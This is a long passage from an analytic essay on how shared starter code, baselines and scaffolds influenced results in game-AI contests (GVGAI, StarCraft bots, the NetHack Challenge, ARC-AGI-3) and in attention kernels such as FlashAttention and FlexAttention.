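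YOLOBOT, a strong agent when it had a simulator, did poorly without one in the 2017 learning track. Its developers had replaced MCTS with a simple rule that moved the character towards a chosen object. They attributed the poor result to their own model of what happens when objects collide, which the agent now relied on for some of the predictions the simulator had provided.

The interface was only one of the problems. Learning a game from experience is harder than searching with a simulator, and agents in 2017 had only five minutes to learn each game. Hu and colleagues also point out that the early test levels looked very different from the practice levels. Some had different screen sizes, which stopped certain learning programs from working. The organisers made the levels more alike in 2020, but four of that year's five submissions still finished below the random agent. The fifth won with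 a method that Hu and colleagues had developed.

Those four submissions all used algorithms from Stable-Baselines, a software library of ready-made learning methods, so entrants had apparently moved from one shared starting point to another. The 2018 edition received only two submissions, even though it supplied three modern learning agents as samples.

A separate experiment shows the effect of the interface more clearly because it kept the agents the same. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tested agents from the 2014 and 2015 contests in less reliable environments, for example with an inaccurate forward model. YOLOBOT and another winner, Return42, did badly because they depended on finding exact paths. MCTS was fairly robust, and sample agents rose to the top of the rankings. The accurate simulator had therefore helped determine which designs looked best.

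### Other reasons why MCTS was popular

MCTS may have spread because it suited the task. It needs a simulator but no knowledge of the particular game, and it can return a move whenever time runs out. It was also already well known. Świechowski, Mańdziuk and Ong (2015), in *Specialization of a UCT-based General Game Playing Program to Single-Player Games*, describe it as the method used by the best programs in general game playing, an older contest in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games and play them. Many entrants would probably have chosen MCTS even if the organisers had not supplied it.

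Two entrants built on the sample genetic algorithm, although it won 19 of 50 practice games and the sample MCTS agent won 27. They could have discovered this by running both. Their choice is slight evidence that supplying code made some difference, but they may have had other reasons to prefer the genetic algorithm, and two entrants are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Entrants moved away from the sample agent's approach, Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS). The master's thesis *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (Soemers, 2016) reports that many agents used MCTS in 2014 but that it was less dominant in 2015, when Iterated Width and path-finding methods did better. The sample MCTS agent came 31st in one of the 2015 contests, with a win rate of 12%, partly because the games had become harder. Entrants seem to have left the baseline because it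 ranked poorly on new games, even though its code was still available.

Agents using some form of MCTS won six of the eight single-player editions up to 2018, counting OLETS and YOLOBOT. MCTS was also common in research. The survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues covers at least a dozen attempts to improve it for these games, most of which helped in some games but not others. Even the best agents rarely won more than about half the games in a contest set. This could mean that researchers put too much effort into one family of methods, or that the games were very hard to play at 40 milliseconds a move.

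The samples also made research easier to start. The organisers say the samples gave master's students a program to extend and a score to compare with. In one project, a student changed MCTS to plan in longer sequences of moves, each aimed at a smaller goal, and the resulting agent beat the sample MCTS agent in most of the games tested. Because every entrant had the MCTS sample, the contest's results cannot show how many would have written an MCTS agent without it.

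## StarCraft bots and their common ancestors

The StarCraft competitions offer better evidence about copying, because the organisers asked entrants whether they had built on existing code. In *StarCraft: Brood War*, a war game from 1998, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies until one destroys the other. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Programs that play the game are called bots.

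### Why authors borrow code

A bot takes a long time to write because it must choose a strategy, manage workers, place buildings, scout and fight, and a serious mistake in any of these can lose the game. As Čertický, Churchill and colleagues explain in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, a bot may command hundreds of units at once, with a fraction of a second for each decision and only a partial view of the map. Johan de Jong, in the *AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition* survey, reports spending two years of spare time on his bot BananaBrain, which has about 17,000 lines of code.

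The BWAPI interface, first released in 2009, made bots possible by letting outside programs read the state of the game and give orders. The AIIDE competition, which began in 2010 at the research conference of the same name, made it easier to reuse other people's bots. Since 2011, it has required entrants to submit their source code, which the organisers publish after the contest. Churchill gives three reasons for the rule in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*. Newcomers could modify an earlier bot, organisers could look for cheating in the code instead of watching thousands of games, and each year's entrants could learn from the last. The team behind Overmind, the 2010 winner, did not want its code published and did not enter the bot in 2011, although it also said that Overmind had turned out to be easy to beat with an early attack.

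Publishing code did not bring in more entrants immediately. Only eight bots competed in 2013. In the *2013 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition Report*, Churchill (2013) blamed the low number mostly on the time needed to write a bot and on the same few bots winning every year. He told newcomers that they no longer had to start from scratch. There were 28 entrants by 2017, but shared code was not the only possible cause of the increase. By then, an online league had begun streaming bot matches around the clock, and the game's publisher had made StarCraft free. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition website offers newcomers both a complete bot to modify (UAlbertaBot) and a minimal starter program (STARTcraft).

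### From UAlbertaBot to the forks of Locutus

Churchill and Michael Buro led the six students who wrote UAlbertaBot in 2010. The first version relied on a library of ready-made functions and had so many faults that they rewrote it for 2011. Two of its later modules are still unusual. One searches for the fastest build order for a given set of units and buildings. The other simulates a battle before it happens, and the bot attacks if the simulation predicts a win and retreats otherwise. UAlbertaBot won the 2013 competition, and by 2017 it was the basis of more than ten other bots.

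Jay Scott started one of these, Steamhammer, in December 2016. In his survey answer, Scott calls UAlbertaBot "a strong base" that he is gradually restructuring. Bruce Nielsen, a software engineer, then forked Steamhammer to make Locutus. Nielsen says in the same survey that he wanted to get started quickly and has since changed parts of almost everything.

Locutus and four of its forks entered the 2018 competition. In *Locutus*, Nielsen calls the forks relatively shallow and says the organisers eventually disqualified two for being too similar to his bot. Before the disqualifications, Locutus and its forks held every place from third to seventh, according to *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*, an analysis on Scott's blog. One fork, CSE, finished above Locutus. According to Ecosyste.ms' *BetaStar*, a team at Nanjing University then built another bot on CSE. That bot was the fifth generation in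 a line that began with UAlbertaBot.

The table shows the top five bots in the 2019 competition and two other entrants whose authors named a parent bot. The win rates come from *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019).

| Rank | Bot | Games won | Starting code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locutus | 90.24% | Steamhammer | Author's survey answer |
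| 2 | PurpleWave | 88.89% | No known parent | Published description |
| 3 | DaQin | 69.39% | Locutus | Another team's survey answer |
| 4 | BananaBrain | 67.67% | None, apart from a map library | Author's survey answer |
| 5 | Iron | 52.08% | No known parent | Published description |
| Below 5 | Steamhammer | – | UAlbertaBot | Author's survey answer |
| Below 5 | XiaoYi | – | SAIDA, the 2018 winner | Authors' survey answer |

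The evidence for DaQin is second-hand. In the *AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition* survey, Lu, Zheng and colleagues, who built XiaoYi, say that DaQin and CSE were improved versions of Locutus. The only evidence for PurpleWave and Iron is that Čertický and colleagues describe their designs without naming a parent, though they name one for several other bots.

Judging a bot's ancestry from its play or program files is risky. Nielsen released a bot called Stardust in 2020. Scott's *new bot Stardust* (2020) examined the download and concluded that the bot was developed from Locutus. Nielsen replied that he had written Stardust from scratch. The download played as Locutus on other people's computers because he had hidden the new bot inside it to stop rivals from training against Stardust.

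The 2019 results do not show that forking produces better or worse bots. Each bot played about 1,300 games, and Locutus won around 18 more than PurpleWave. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. DaQin and BananaBrain finished almost as close together. The bots' developers also differed in skill and available time.

### New methods and tuning

Many forks of UAlbertaBot and its descendants added a new method, usually by replacing one module. The bot cpac used a neural network, trained on many recorded games, to decide which units to produce. KillAll learned to make the same decision by trial and error. According to Lu and colleagues, CSE used a neural network to predict build orders, the sequences in which a player constructs units and buildings. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* reports that the third-placed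 team in 2018 needed only six weeks because it adopted existing code. LetaBot used Monte Carlo tree search to move groups of units around the map. Its author told Rock Paper Shotgun that he chose UAlbertaBot's framework because it was modular.

Three of these four bots use their new method to decide what to build. Starting from a working bot helps researchers a great deal, because they can test an idea about production without first solving combat. But it may also steer them towards ideas that fit one module and away from ideas that would require a different overall design.

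The new methods were often a small part of the bot. *cpac Survey* describes cpac as mainly hard-coded rules, and BetaStar's developers attribute its strength mainly to rules and human knowledge, although it has a machine learning module. XiaoYi's team spent three months adding strategies and units to SAIDA's rules and ran out of time to add machine learning. Nielsen reports that his 2019 changes to Locutus were mostly bug fixes, tighter decisions and a couple of surprise openings. This tuning worked. Churchill and Kelly judged the top two bots of 2019 stronger than any earlier entrant and estimated that SAIDA would have come third.

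Bots without a known parent varied more in their basic structure. Iron treats each unit as a separate agent that switches between 25 behaviours. PurpleWave breaks large goals into smaller tasks, simulates battles and then lets each unit decide whether to follow the squad's tactics. Tscmoo, which won in 2015, uses its author's own battle simulator, map analysis and path-finding, and Čertický and colleagues call it one of the most strategically varied bots. These descriptions suggest that forking narrowed the range of designs, but nobody has counted approaches across all the StarCraft entrants the way the researchers did for the TopCoder contest.

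However, independent authors did not necessarily use more advanced AI. SAIDA's developers at Samsung wrote its strategies by hand, and PurpleWave is mostly rules too. Independent authors also arrived at some of the same methods. In 2012, UAlbertaBot chose between its strategies with UCB1, the kind of formula the sample MCTS agent used to choose moves. BananaBrain also uses UCB1 to choose strategies, although de Jong wrote his code from scratch, so a shared method is poor evidence of shared code.

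Nielsen's history shows how a fork can lead to more variety later. He says he forked Steamhammer to try bot development without investing too much time, became hooked after about half a year, and started Stardust soon after the 2018 competition. Stardust's production system recalculates what to build at every step of the game instead of following fixed build orders. Its armies keep a constant distance from the enemy, while those in Locutus still moved back and forth along a line, as UAlbertaBot's did. Nielsen might never have created this unusual movement system if he had needed to write a whole bot before his first match.

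Starting from a strong bot also has drawbacks. In *Steamhammer*, a page he updated in October 2026, Scott warns that Steamhammer, Locutus and Iron lock newcomers into a complex design, and he recommends STARTcraft for more freedom. He adds that "with AI coding, you can start anywhere", and suspects that AI coding explains why rival bots have improved so quickly in recent months. If he is right, the main reason to fork a bot is becoming weaker.

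### Faults that bots share

Shared code can make many bots fail at once. In 2010, many entrants in the first CIG competition, another annual StarCraft contest, used a map-analysis library called BWTA, which crashed on the organisers' custom maps. So many games failed that the organisers could not name a winner. Locutus later inherited BWTA from UAlbertaBot through Steamhammer. Nielsen says that the library's awkward requirements typically kept authors from upgrading to newer versions of BWAPI. He eventually removed its analysis functions, which limited Locutus to maps whose analysis had already been saved.

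A more doubtful case comes from CIG 2018. Overkill, a descendant of UAlbertaBot, won 34.68% of its games there, down from 62.75% the year before. Scott (2018), in *CIG 2018*, found that Overkill's published code was identical in both years and that the bot did badly on every map. In the recorded games, it skipped workers and buildings in its build order, which ruined its economy. In a follow-up post, Scott reports similar but milder problems in every Steamhammer game he checked. Steamhammer also descends from UAlbertaBot.

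An inherited fault should usually appear in the parent too, but UAlbertaBot seemed to play almost normally. Its win rate fell only from 65.59% to 60.58%, a change similar to that of several other returning bots. Tyr, which shares no code with UAlbertaBot, had broken build orders in all of the few games Scott checked. He did not establish the cause.

The competition's settings are a plausible explanation. A reader of Scott's blog tested Overkill with delays of three and six game frames between giving an order and carrying it out. After five minutes, Overkill had 26 supply, a measure of army and workforce size, with the three-frame delay and 18 with the six-frame delay. This could explain what happened to Overkill, but not why UAlbertaBot did not have the same problem. UAlbertaBot's developers may have fixed a fault that the forks had already copied, or the forks' developers may have introduced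 similar faults separately. Running the exact versions of UAlbertaBot that the forks were copied from, under both delays, would help settle the question.

Scott's analysis of the 2018 AIIDE competition provides somewhat better evidence of shared weaknesses. AIUR, one of the bots it covers, chooses between six openings and learns which work against each opponent. Against Locutus, CSE, BlueBlueSky and DaQin, all 48 of AIUR's wins came from two surprise attacks, one that builds defensive towers inside the enemy's base and one that uses invisible soldiers. AIUR had other ways of beating ISAMind, the remaining member of the family. The weaknesses also varied in severity, since the tower attack won 43% of its games against BlueBlueSky but only 10% against Locutus. AIUR also repeated openings that had worked, so it barely tested some of the others.

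### How different a fork must be

Near-identical entrants can distort a competition's results. In 2018, each AIIDE bot had 26 opponents. Suppose a new tactic raises a bot's chance of beating Locutus from 50% to 80%. If only Locutus has that weakness, the tactic adds about 1.2 percentage points to the bot's overall win rate. If four forks of Locutus share the weakness, the tactic adds 5.8 points, enough to change the ranking even though the bot has improved against only one design.

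The AIIDE organisers ask for "significant modification" of UAlbertaBot but set no minimum. AIST (2018), a smaller knockout tournament, requires forks to differ from the original in at least 15% of their code. The changes must also be "significant and not filler", a standard its organisers admit is subjective. Such a rule gives organisers a stated reason to reject copies with a new name and a few altered settings.

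A percentage is a poor measure of originality, though, because it depends on the size of the original. Locutus has about 135,000 lines, so 15% would be about 20,000, more than all of BananaBrain. Steamhammer has 45,000 lines of its own and another 82,000 in UAlbertaBot's build-order search, which it doesn't use when playing Zerg. Deleting the search would remove 65% of the code without changing how the Zerg bot plays. A fork of UAlbertaBot could also play very differently with almost no new code, because UAlbertaBot keeps its strategies in a separate settings file.

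The rule also cannot protect an author from rivals who study the code to find its weaknesses. Nielsen believes he lost a chance of finishing in the top three in 2018 by being too open, partly because CSE used an opening designed to exploit the way Locutus reacts. He responded to that year's shallow forks with a stricter licence, which lets rivals study the code but requires his permission to enter a bot based on Locutus in a public tournament. In *Stardust*, he sets a similar condition for his newer bot, which plays Protoss. He says he will probably approve forks that play Zerg or Terran but be much stricter with Protoss ones. A fork that changes race has to replace at least its units and build orders, so Nielsen's preference may produce more variety than a 15% rule does.

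## NetHack and ARC-AGI-3, tested with and without custom-built agents

The StarCraft organisers had to decide how much borrowed code to allow in an entry. In two other game tests, the harder decision was how much human knowledge of the game to allow. The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge allowed any amount and gave separate prizes to agents that learned to play and hand-written agents. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from 2026, tries to keep such knowledge out of its official scores because its makers want to measure language models rather than the people who write scaffolds for them.

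### A baseline for one half of the NetHack contest

In NetHack, a text-mode game from 1987, the player explores about 50 levels of a dungeon, finds an amulet and escapes with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. Winning takes hundreds of thousands of moves. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and sent in 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers ranked agents by games won and then by median in-game score, since no agent came close to winning.

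The $20,000 in prizes covered four categories, including the best agent that made substantial use of a neural network and the best that used none. Only the neural entrants received a baseline, a network that learned by trial and error and came with training code and two trained copies. During the contest, one team published a second baseline that averaged about 700 points after less than a day's training on one graphics card, compared with about 400 for the original. People who wrote agents by hand had to start from scratch, and their programs were often many thousands of lines long.

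The vast majority of neural submissions grew out of these two baselines and used policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a network to favour actions that led to high scores. The versions used here did not build a model of the game for planning ahead. A baseline that narrowed the search would produce this pattern, but policy gradients, like MCTS in the arcade games, were already popular, so many entrants would probably have used them anyway. Hambro and colleagues also didn't count approaches among the hand-written agents, which may have been just as alike. The top ones all relied on large routines for particular goals, such as finding a certain town.

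Hand-written agents took the first three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best agent in the neural category. Both agents were far from mastering the game, since human players who win average 6.98 million points.

AutoAscend uses hand-written strategies that can interrupt one another. It stops exploring to fight when a monster appears, and stops fighting when it needs emergency healing. In a fight, it scores 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and takes the highest-scoring one. It eats fresh corpses until full, then falls back on rations, and prays when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. A network that learns from scores alone has to discover each of these rules by trial and error.

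RAPH, which won the neural prize, was also largely hand-written. Its team trained a network, based on the organisers' baseline, to choose moves in a fight, and wrote rules for eating, exploring and managing equipment. The contest's categories therefore understate how much human knowledge helped, because the best "neural" score also depended on it.

The contest ran a year before ReAct appeared, so its ranking of methods is out of date. AutoAscend's score measures its authors' ability, since they wrote all of its rules, which work in any NetHack dungeon but not in other games. The score of a language model in a scaffold is harder to interpret because the model and the scaffold's author both contribute to it.

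### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of increasingly hard levels. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

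Unlike the main General Video Game AI contest, ARC-AGI-3 provides no forward model, so an agent must learn the rules by playing.

Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is:

level score = (h / a)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 therefore gets 25%. Agents get a small bonus for beating the human, and later levels count for more. Testers stop an agent once it has used about five times as many actions as the human, so an agent that would have solved every level with six times as many actions scores zero.

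Reasoning, writing code and using other tools do not count as actions. A scaffold that lets the model write its own simulator and use it to test plans between moves can therefore reduce the number of actions, and the extra work does not lower the score.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, which requires sending the games to the model makers' servers, and another 55 fully private games for a prize competition.

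### The case against custom scaffolds

On the official leaderboard, every model originally got the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation wanted to test models the way it tests people who have never heard of the games. It worried that a scaffold's author could write the answers into the scaffold. As an extreme example, it released a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on all the public games. Even an author who had never seen a particular game could add strategies that suit this kind of puzzle, which would raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

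Under these rules, the leading models' initial scores were 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok 4.20.

The foundation also hired researchers to build general-purpose custom scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a version of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that the benefit of custom scaffolds does not carry over to games their developers have not seen.

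Those two examples do not support that conclusion. The 97.1% came on TR87, which was not one of the researchers' three games and so was unfamiliar by the foundation's own account. The examples suggest that a scaffold can help enormously with one new game and not at all with another. They also rule out one explanation for the low scores, as the foundation acknowledges, because Opus could evidently read the grids and use the controls.

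### What the official scaffold left out

Even the official test needs a scaffold that shows the model each new grid and determines how much of the earlier play to include. The scaffold's design affected both the scores and what people concluded from them.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the models' failures to how they reasoned. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory of a game. GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect central to one game but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was, comparing it to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the analysis covered 160 runs and found three patterns of error behind scores below 1%.

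OpenAI then looked at the scaffold. Its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had finished Pokémon FireRed and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest part.

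A person who forgot their train of thought after every move might also keep wondering what game they were playing. OpenAI examined Sol, not GPT-5.5, so this is only a possible explanation for the earlier failures. But it shows how a fault in a shared scaffold can look like a fault in the model, even to researchers who read the transcripts carefully.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but neither setting contains any information about the games.

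François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted the change. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He acknowledged that models are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

### Two official scores for each model

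ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions, described in its testing policy. The Standard condition uses the same minimal scaffold for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter condition uses the company's own features for managing memory, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Both exclude extra tools by default.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive both scores, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the other scores in this table, which the foundation released on 4 December.

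| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points on the Standard scores, but the two are 2.5 points apart when they use their makers' memory features. The foundation runs each test once, so a difference that small may be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain gaps of 30 points or more that all go in the same direction.

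Under the Standard condition, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 96.7% with reasoning turned off. One possible explanation is that, under the Standard condition, the model spent much of the extra reasoning working out again what it had already worked out. The best adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

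Constantin's headline goes too far, though. She rightly warns that people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard scaffold. But when both models used the Standard scaffold, Astra still scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, so most of the improvement remains.

Which condition is fairer depends on what the test is for. The foundation says it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure. People remember their own thoughts as they play, so the adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, is closer to the human test. The Standard condition, however, is the same for every company, and it lets readers see exactly what the model carried forward, whereas the reasoning an adapter preserves is hidden from outsiders. The Standard condition also measures a real skill, judging what is worth writing down. Claude Fable 5.2 may lead because it takes better notes, rather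 than because it is better at the games.

### Scores from custom scaffolds

Other developers built whole agent systems rather than only changing memory settings. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reached 99.95% across 25 games with a scaffold that keeps the full history in an outside log and retrieves only the parts it needs. The model wrote 734 scripts in the process.

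These scores are hard to interpret. The foundation lists custom systems separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* requires entries to be general-purpose and reproducible, but developers report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games, which anyone can play before writing a scaffold. NVIDIA's 30% baseline matches Opus 5's score on the official leaderboard, but outsiders can run only the public games, so NVIDIA's two figures may not come from the same games.

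The prize competition provides a better check, because ARC Prize keeps its games hidden from entrants. It also requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the strongest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with downloadable weights, inside the coding scaffold Codex. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saves to files what it has confirmed and ruled out, along with any scripts worth reusing. This entry scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible to entrants during the contest. Faisal reports that the overall winner, Tufa Labs, finished with 72.56%.

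Frieder's agent did not train on the test games, and his scaffold can't have contained their solutions. But the scaffold contained advice on investigating an unknown game, which the foundation would count as help with this type of puzzle. Frieder also compressed the model and used further training on recorded agent runs in one of his selected entries, and he credits the result to many such choices together. Without a score for the same model under the minimal scaffold, his result cannot show how much the scaffold added.

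### Whose ability a score measures

A custom scaffold can raise a score by letting the model use an ability it already has, as retained reasoning does, or by supplying the ability itself, as the program that replays human moves does. Most scaffolds fall between these two.

One way to separate the two is to test the scaffold on games its author never saw. The tester runs the same model under the plain and custom scaffolds, on games the author knew and on games the author did not, and compares the gains:

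gain from knowing the games = (custom − plain, on seen games) − (custom − plain, on unseen games)

Suppose a model scores 10% on both the seen and unseen games with the plain scaffold, and the custom scaffold raises this to 90% on the seen games and 40% on the unseen ones. The custom scaffold added 80 points on the seen games and 30 on the unseen ones, so about 50 of the 80 points depended on its author's knowledge of the seen games. The other 30 came from something more general.

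The two sets need to be equally hard, or a scaffold may gain less on the unseen games just because they are harder. The foundation's descriptions conflict on how hard the ARC-AGI-3 sets are. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description.

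The test also depends on what counts as unseen. AutoAscend played a new dungeon in every game and still did well because the rules of NetHack stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3 changes the rules from game to game but keeps the grid, the controls and the progression through levels, all of which a scaffold can exploit. Testing the scaffold on a different kind of game would show whether its methods work more widely.

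Even if a scaffold passes on unseen games, most of the score might come from the scaffold rather than the model. The search programs in the General Video Game AI competition played unfamiliar games without any language model, and someone could build a similar program into a scaffold. To check for this, researchers could keep the scaffold and swap in a weaker model. If the score barely changes, it comes mainly from the scaffold.

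The published results allow a rough version of this check for OpenAI's memory settings. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the adapter. The two sets contain different games, but the gap of more than 60 points is much larger than the 5.5-point difference between Sol's scores on the two sets under the official scaffold. The memory settings also contain no game strategy. The best explanation is that GPT-6 Astra could already solve these games and that the Standard scaffold hid much of this ability.

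Model makers may eventually build the most useful scaffolds into their models, as the foundation expects. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. Frieder's scaffold now tells Qwen to record confirmed and rejected rules. If model makers build in that method too, a future model could do this by itself, and testers would count the resulting score as the model's own.

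## Machine learning frameworks and the ideas that are easy to run

A machine learning framework is a library of ready-made operations for building and training neural networks. It serves much of the field, whereas the toolkits described so far each served one contest or benchmark. PyTorch, one of the most popular frameworks, lets a researcher define a network in a few lines of Python. An idea that fits the library's fast operations is quick to test, while one that doesn't can run many times slower, even if it would eventually work better.

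Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. When the software makes the difference, researchers also call this a software lottery.

### How a few lines of code reach the chip

Most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. When a researcher's code multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch runs a kernel, a small program written for the chip. PyTorch also works out the backward pass, the calculation that determines how to adjust the network during training.

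A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one beside its arithmetic units. A kernel usually reads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back there. If an idea needs five kernels in a row, the chip makes five round trips to main memory and may spend more time moving numbers than calculating. A fused kernel combines several steps so that they need only one round trip.

PyTorch's compiler can fuse simple steps automatically. But *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues) explains that the compiler hands matrix multiplication to separate, prewritten kernels, which it can combine with only the simplest neighbouring steps. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so experts have had to write many of the most valuable fused kernels by hand.

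### Why attention needed its own kernel

Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each token (a word or part of a word) to the others in a text. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. Stacking these lists gives the tables Q, K and V, and the standard formula is:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, and d is the length of each query. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, so the output for a token is a weighted average of the values.

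A text of n tokens produces a table of n² attention scores. For 16,384 tokens, that is 268 million scores, or about half a gigabyte at two bytes each, and a model computes many such tables in parallel. Ordinary PyTorch code writes each table to main memory and reads it back several times.

FlashAttention, a fused kernel from 2022, never stores the whole table. It computes a small tile of scores, uses them and discards them. The difficulty is softmax, which seems to need a complete row before it can start. It divides exp(x − m) for each score x by the sum of these terms across the row, where m is the row's highest score. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum instead. Whenever a higher score appears, it corrects the old sum:

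new sum = old sum × exp(old m − new m) + exp(x − new m)

If the first score is 1 and the second is 3, the sum starts at 1 and becomes 1 × exp(−2) + 1 = 1.135, the same as if both scores had been available at the start. The kernel corrects its partial output the same way. The final output matches ordinary attention apart from rounding, but the memory needed grows in proportion to n instead of n².

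The drawback of FlashAttention is that it makes the attention formula harder to change. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens, to help models handle texts longer than those they trained on. In ordinary PyTorch code, this takes one extra line between computing the scores and applying softmax. FlashAttention does both steps inside one handwritten program, so a researcher has to rewrite that program or go back to the slower PyTorch code.

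Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, describe this as a software lottery and list which kernels supported which variants at the time:

| Variant | FlashAttention-2 | FlashAttention-3 | PyTorch's standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | Yes | No | With a stored table |
| Sliding window (nearby tokens only) | Yes | Yes | With a stored table |
| Prefix (opening text fully visible) | No | No | With a stored table |
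| Soft-capping (limits very high scores) | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbourhood (nearby pixels in an image) | No | No | No |

The stored table has an entry for every pair of tokens, which brings back much of the memory traffic that FlashAttention avoids. FlashAttention-3, then an experimental kernel for newer chips, also lacked two variants that its predecessor supported. Researchers often want to combine variants, and seven optional features give 128 possible combinations, far more than anyone will write kernels for by hand.

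There is some evidence that missing kernels changed what people built. In PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, Dong and colleagues report that the company MosaicML gave "lack of kernel support" as its main reason for abandoning ALiBi. This is a single case, reported by developers announcing a solution to the problem. They also point out that several well-known models used unusual attention variants anyway, including Mistral-7B with sliding windows and Gemma-2 with soft-capping. The companies behind these models could presumably pay engineers to write kernels. The lack of kernels was probably a bigger obstacle for a student with a new variant and no experience of programming GPUs.

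### FlexAttention's two extension points

FlexAttention, which PyTorch released in 2024, keeps a handwritten kernel but leaves two gaps that users can fill with short Python functions.

The first function, score_mod, receives a score and the positions of the two tokens, and returns a new score. It also receives the number of the attention head, one of the parallel copies of attention in a model. ALiBi then takes one line, where q and k are the positions of the tokens supplying the query and the key:

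new score = score + slope[head] × (k − q)

The second, mask_mod, receives the positions but not the score, and returns true if the first token may use the second. A sliding window that looks back at most 1,024 tokens is:

q ≥ k and q − k ≤ 1,024

PyTorch's compiler translates these functions into GPU code, inserts that code into the kernel and derives the backward pass. Users can also join masks with "and" or "or", which solves much of the problem of combinations.

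The mask_mod is a separate function because it lets the kernel skip work, though a score_mod could produce the same result by setting forbidden scores to minus infinity. FlexAttention divides the table of scores into blocks of 128 by 128 and checks in advance which ones the mask leaves empty. A sequence of 16,384 tokens produces 16,384 blocks. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, 8,256 blocks remain. The sliding window leaves 1,116, or 7%. The kernel also checks individual scores only in blocks that the mask partly covers, which Dong and colleagues found made common patterns about 15% faster.

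### What the flexibility costs

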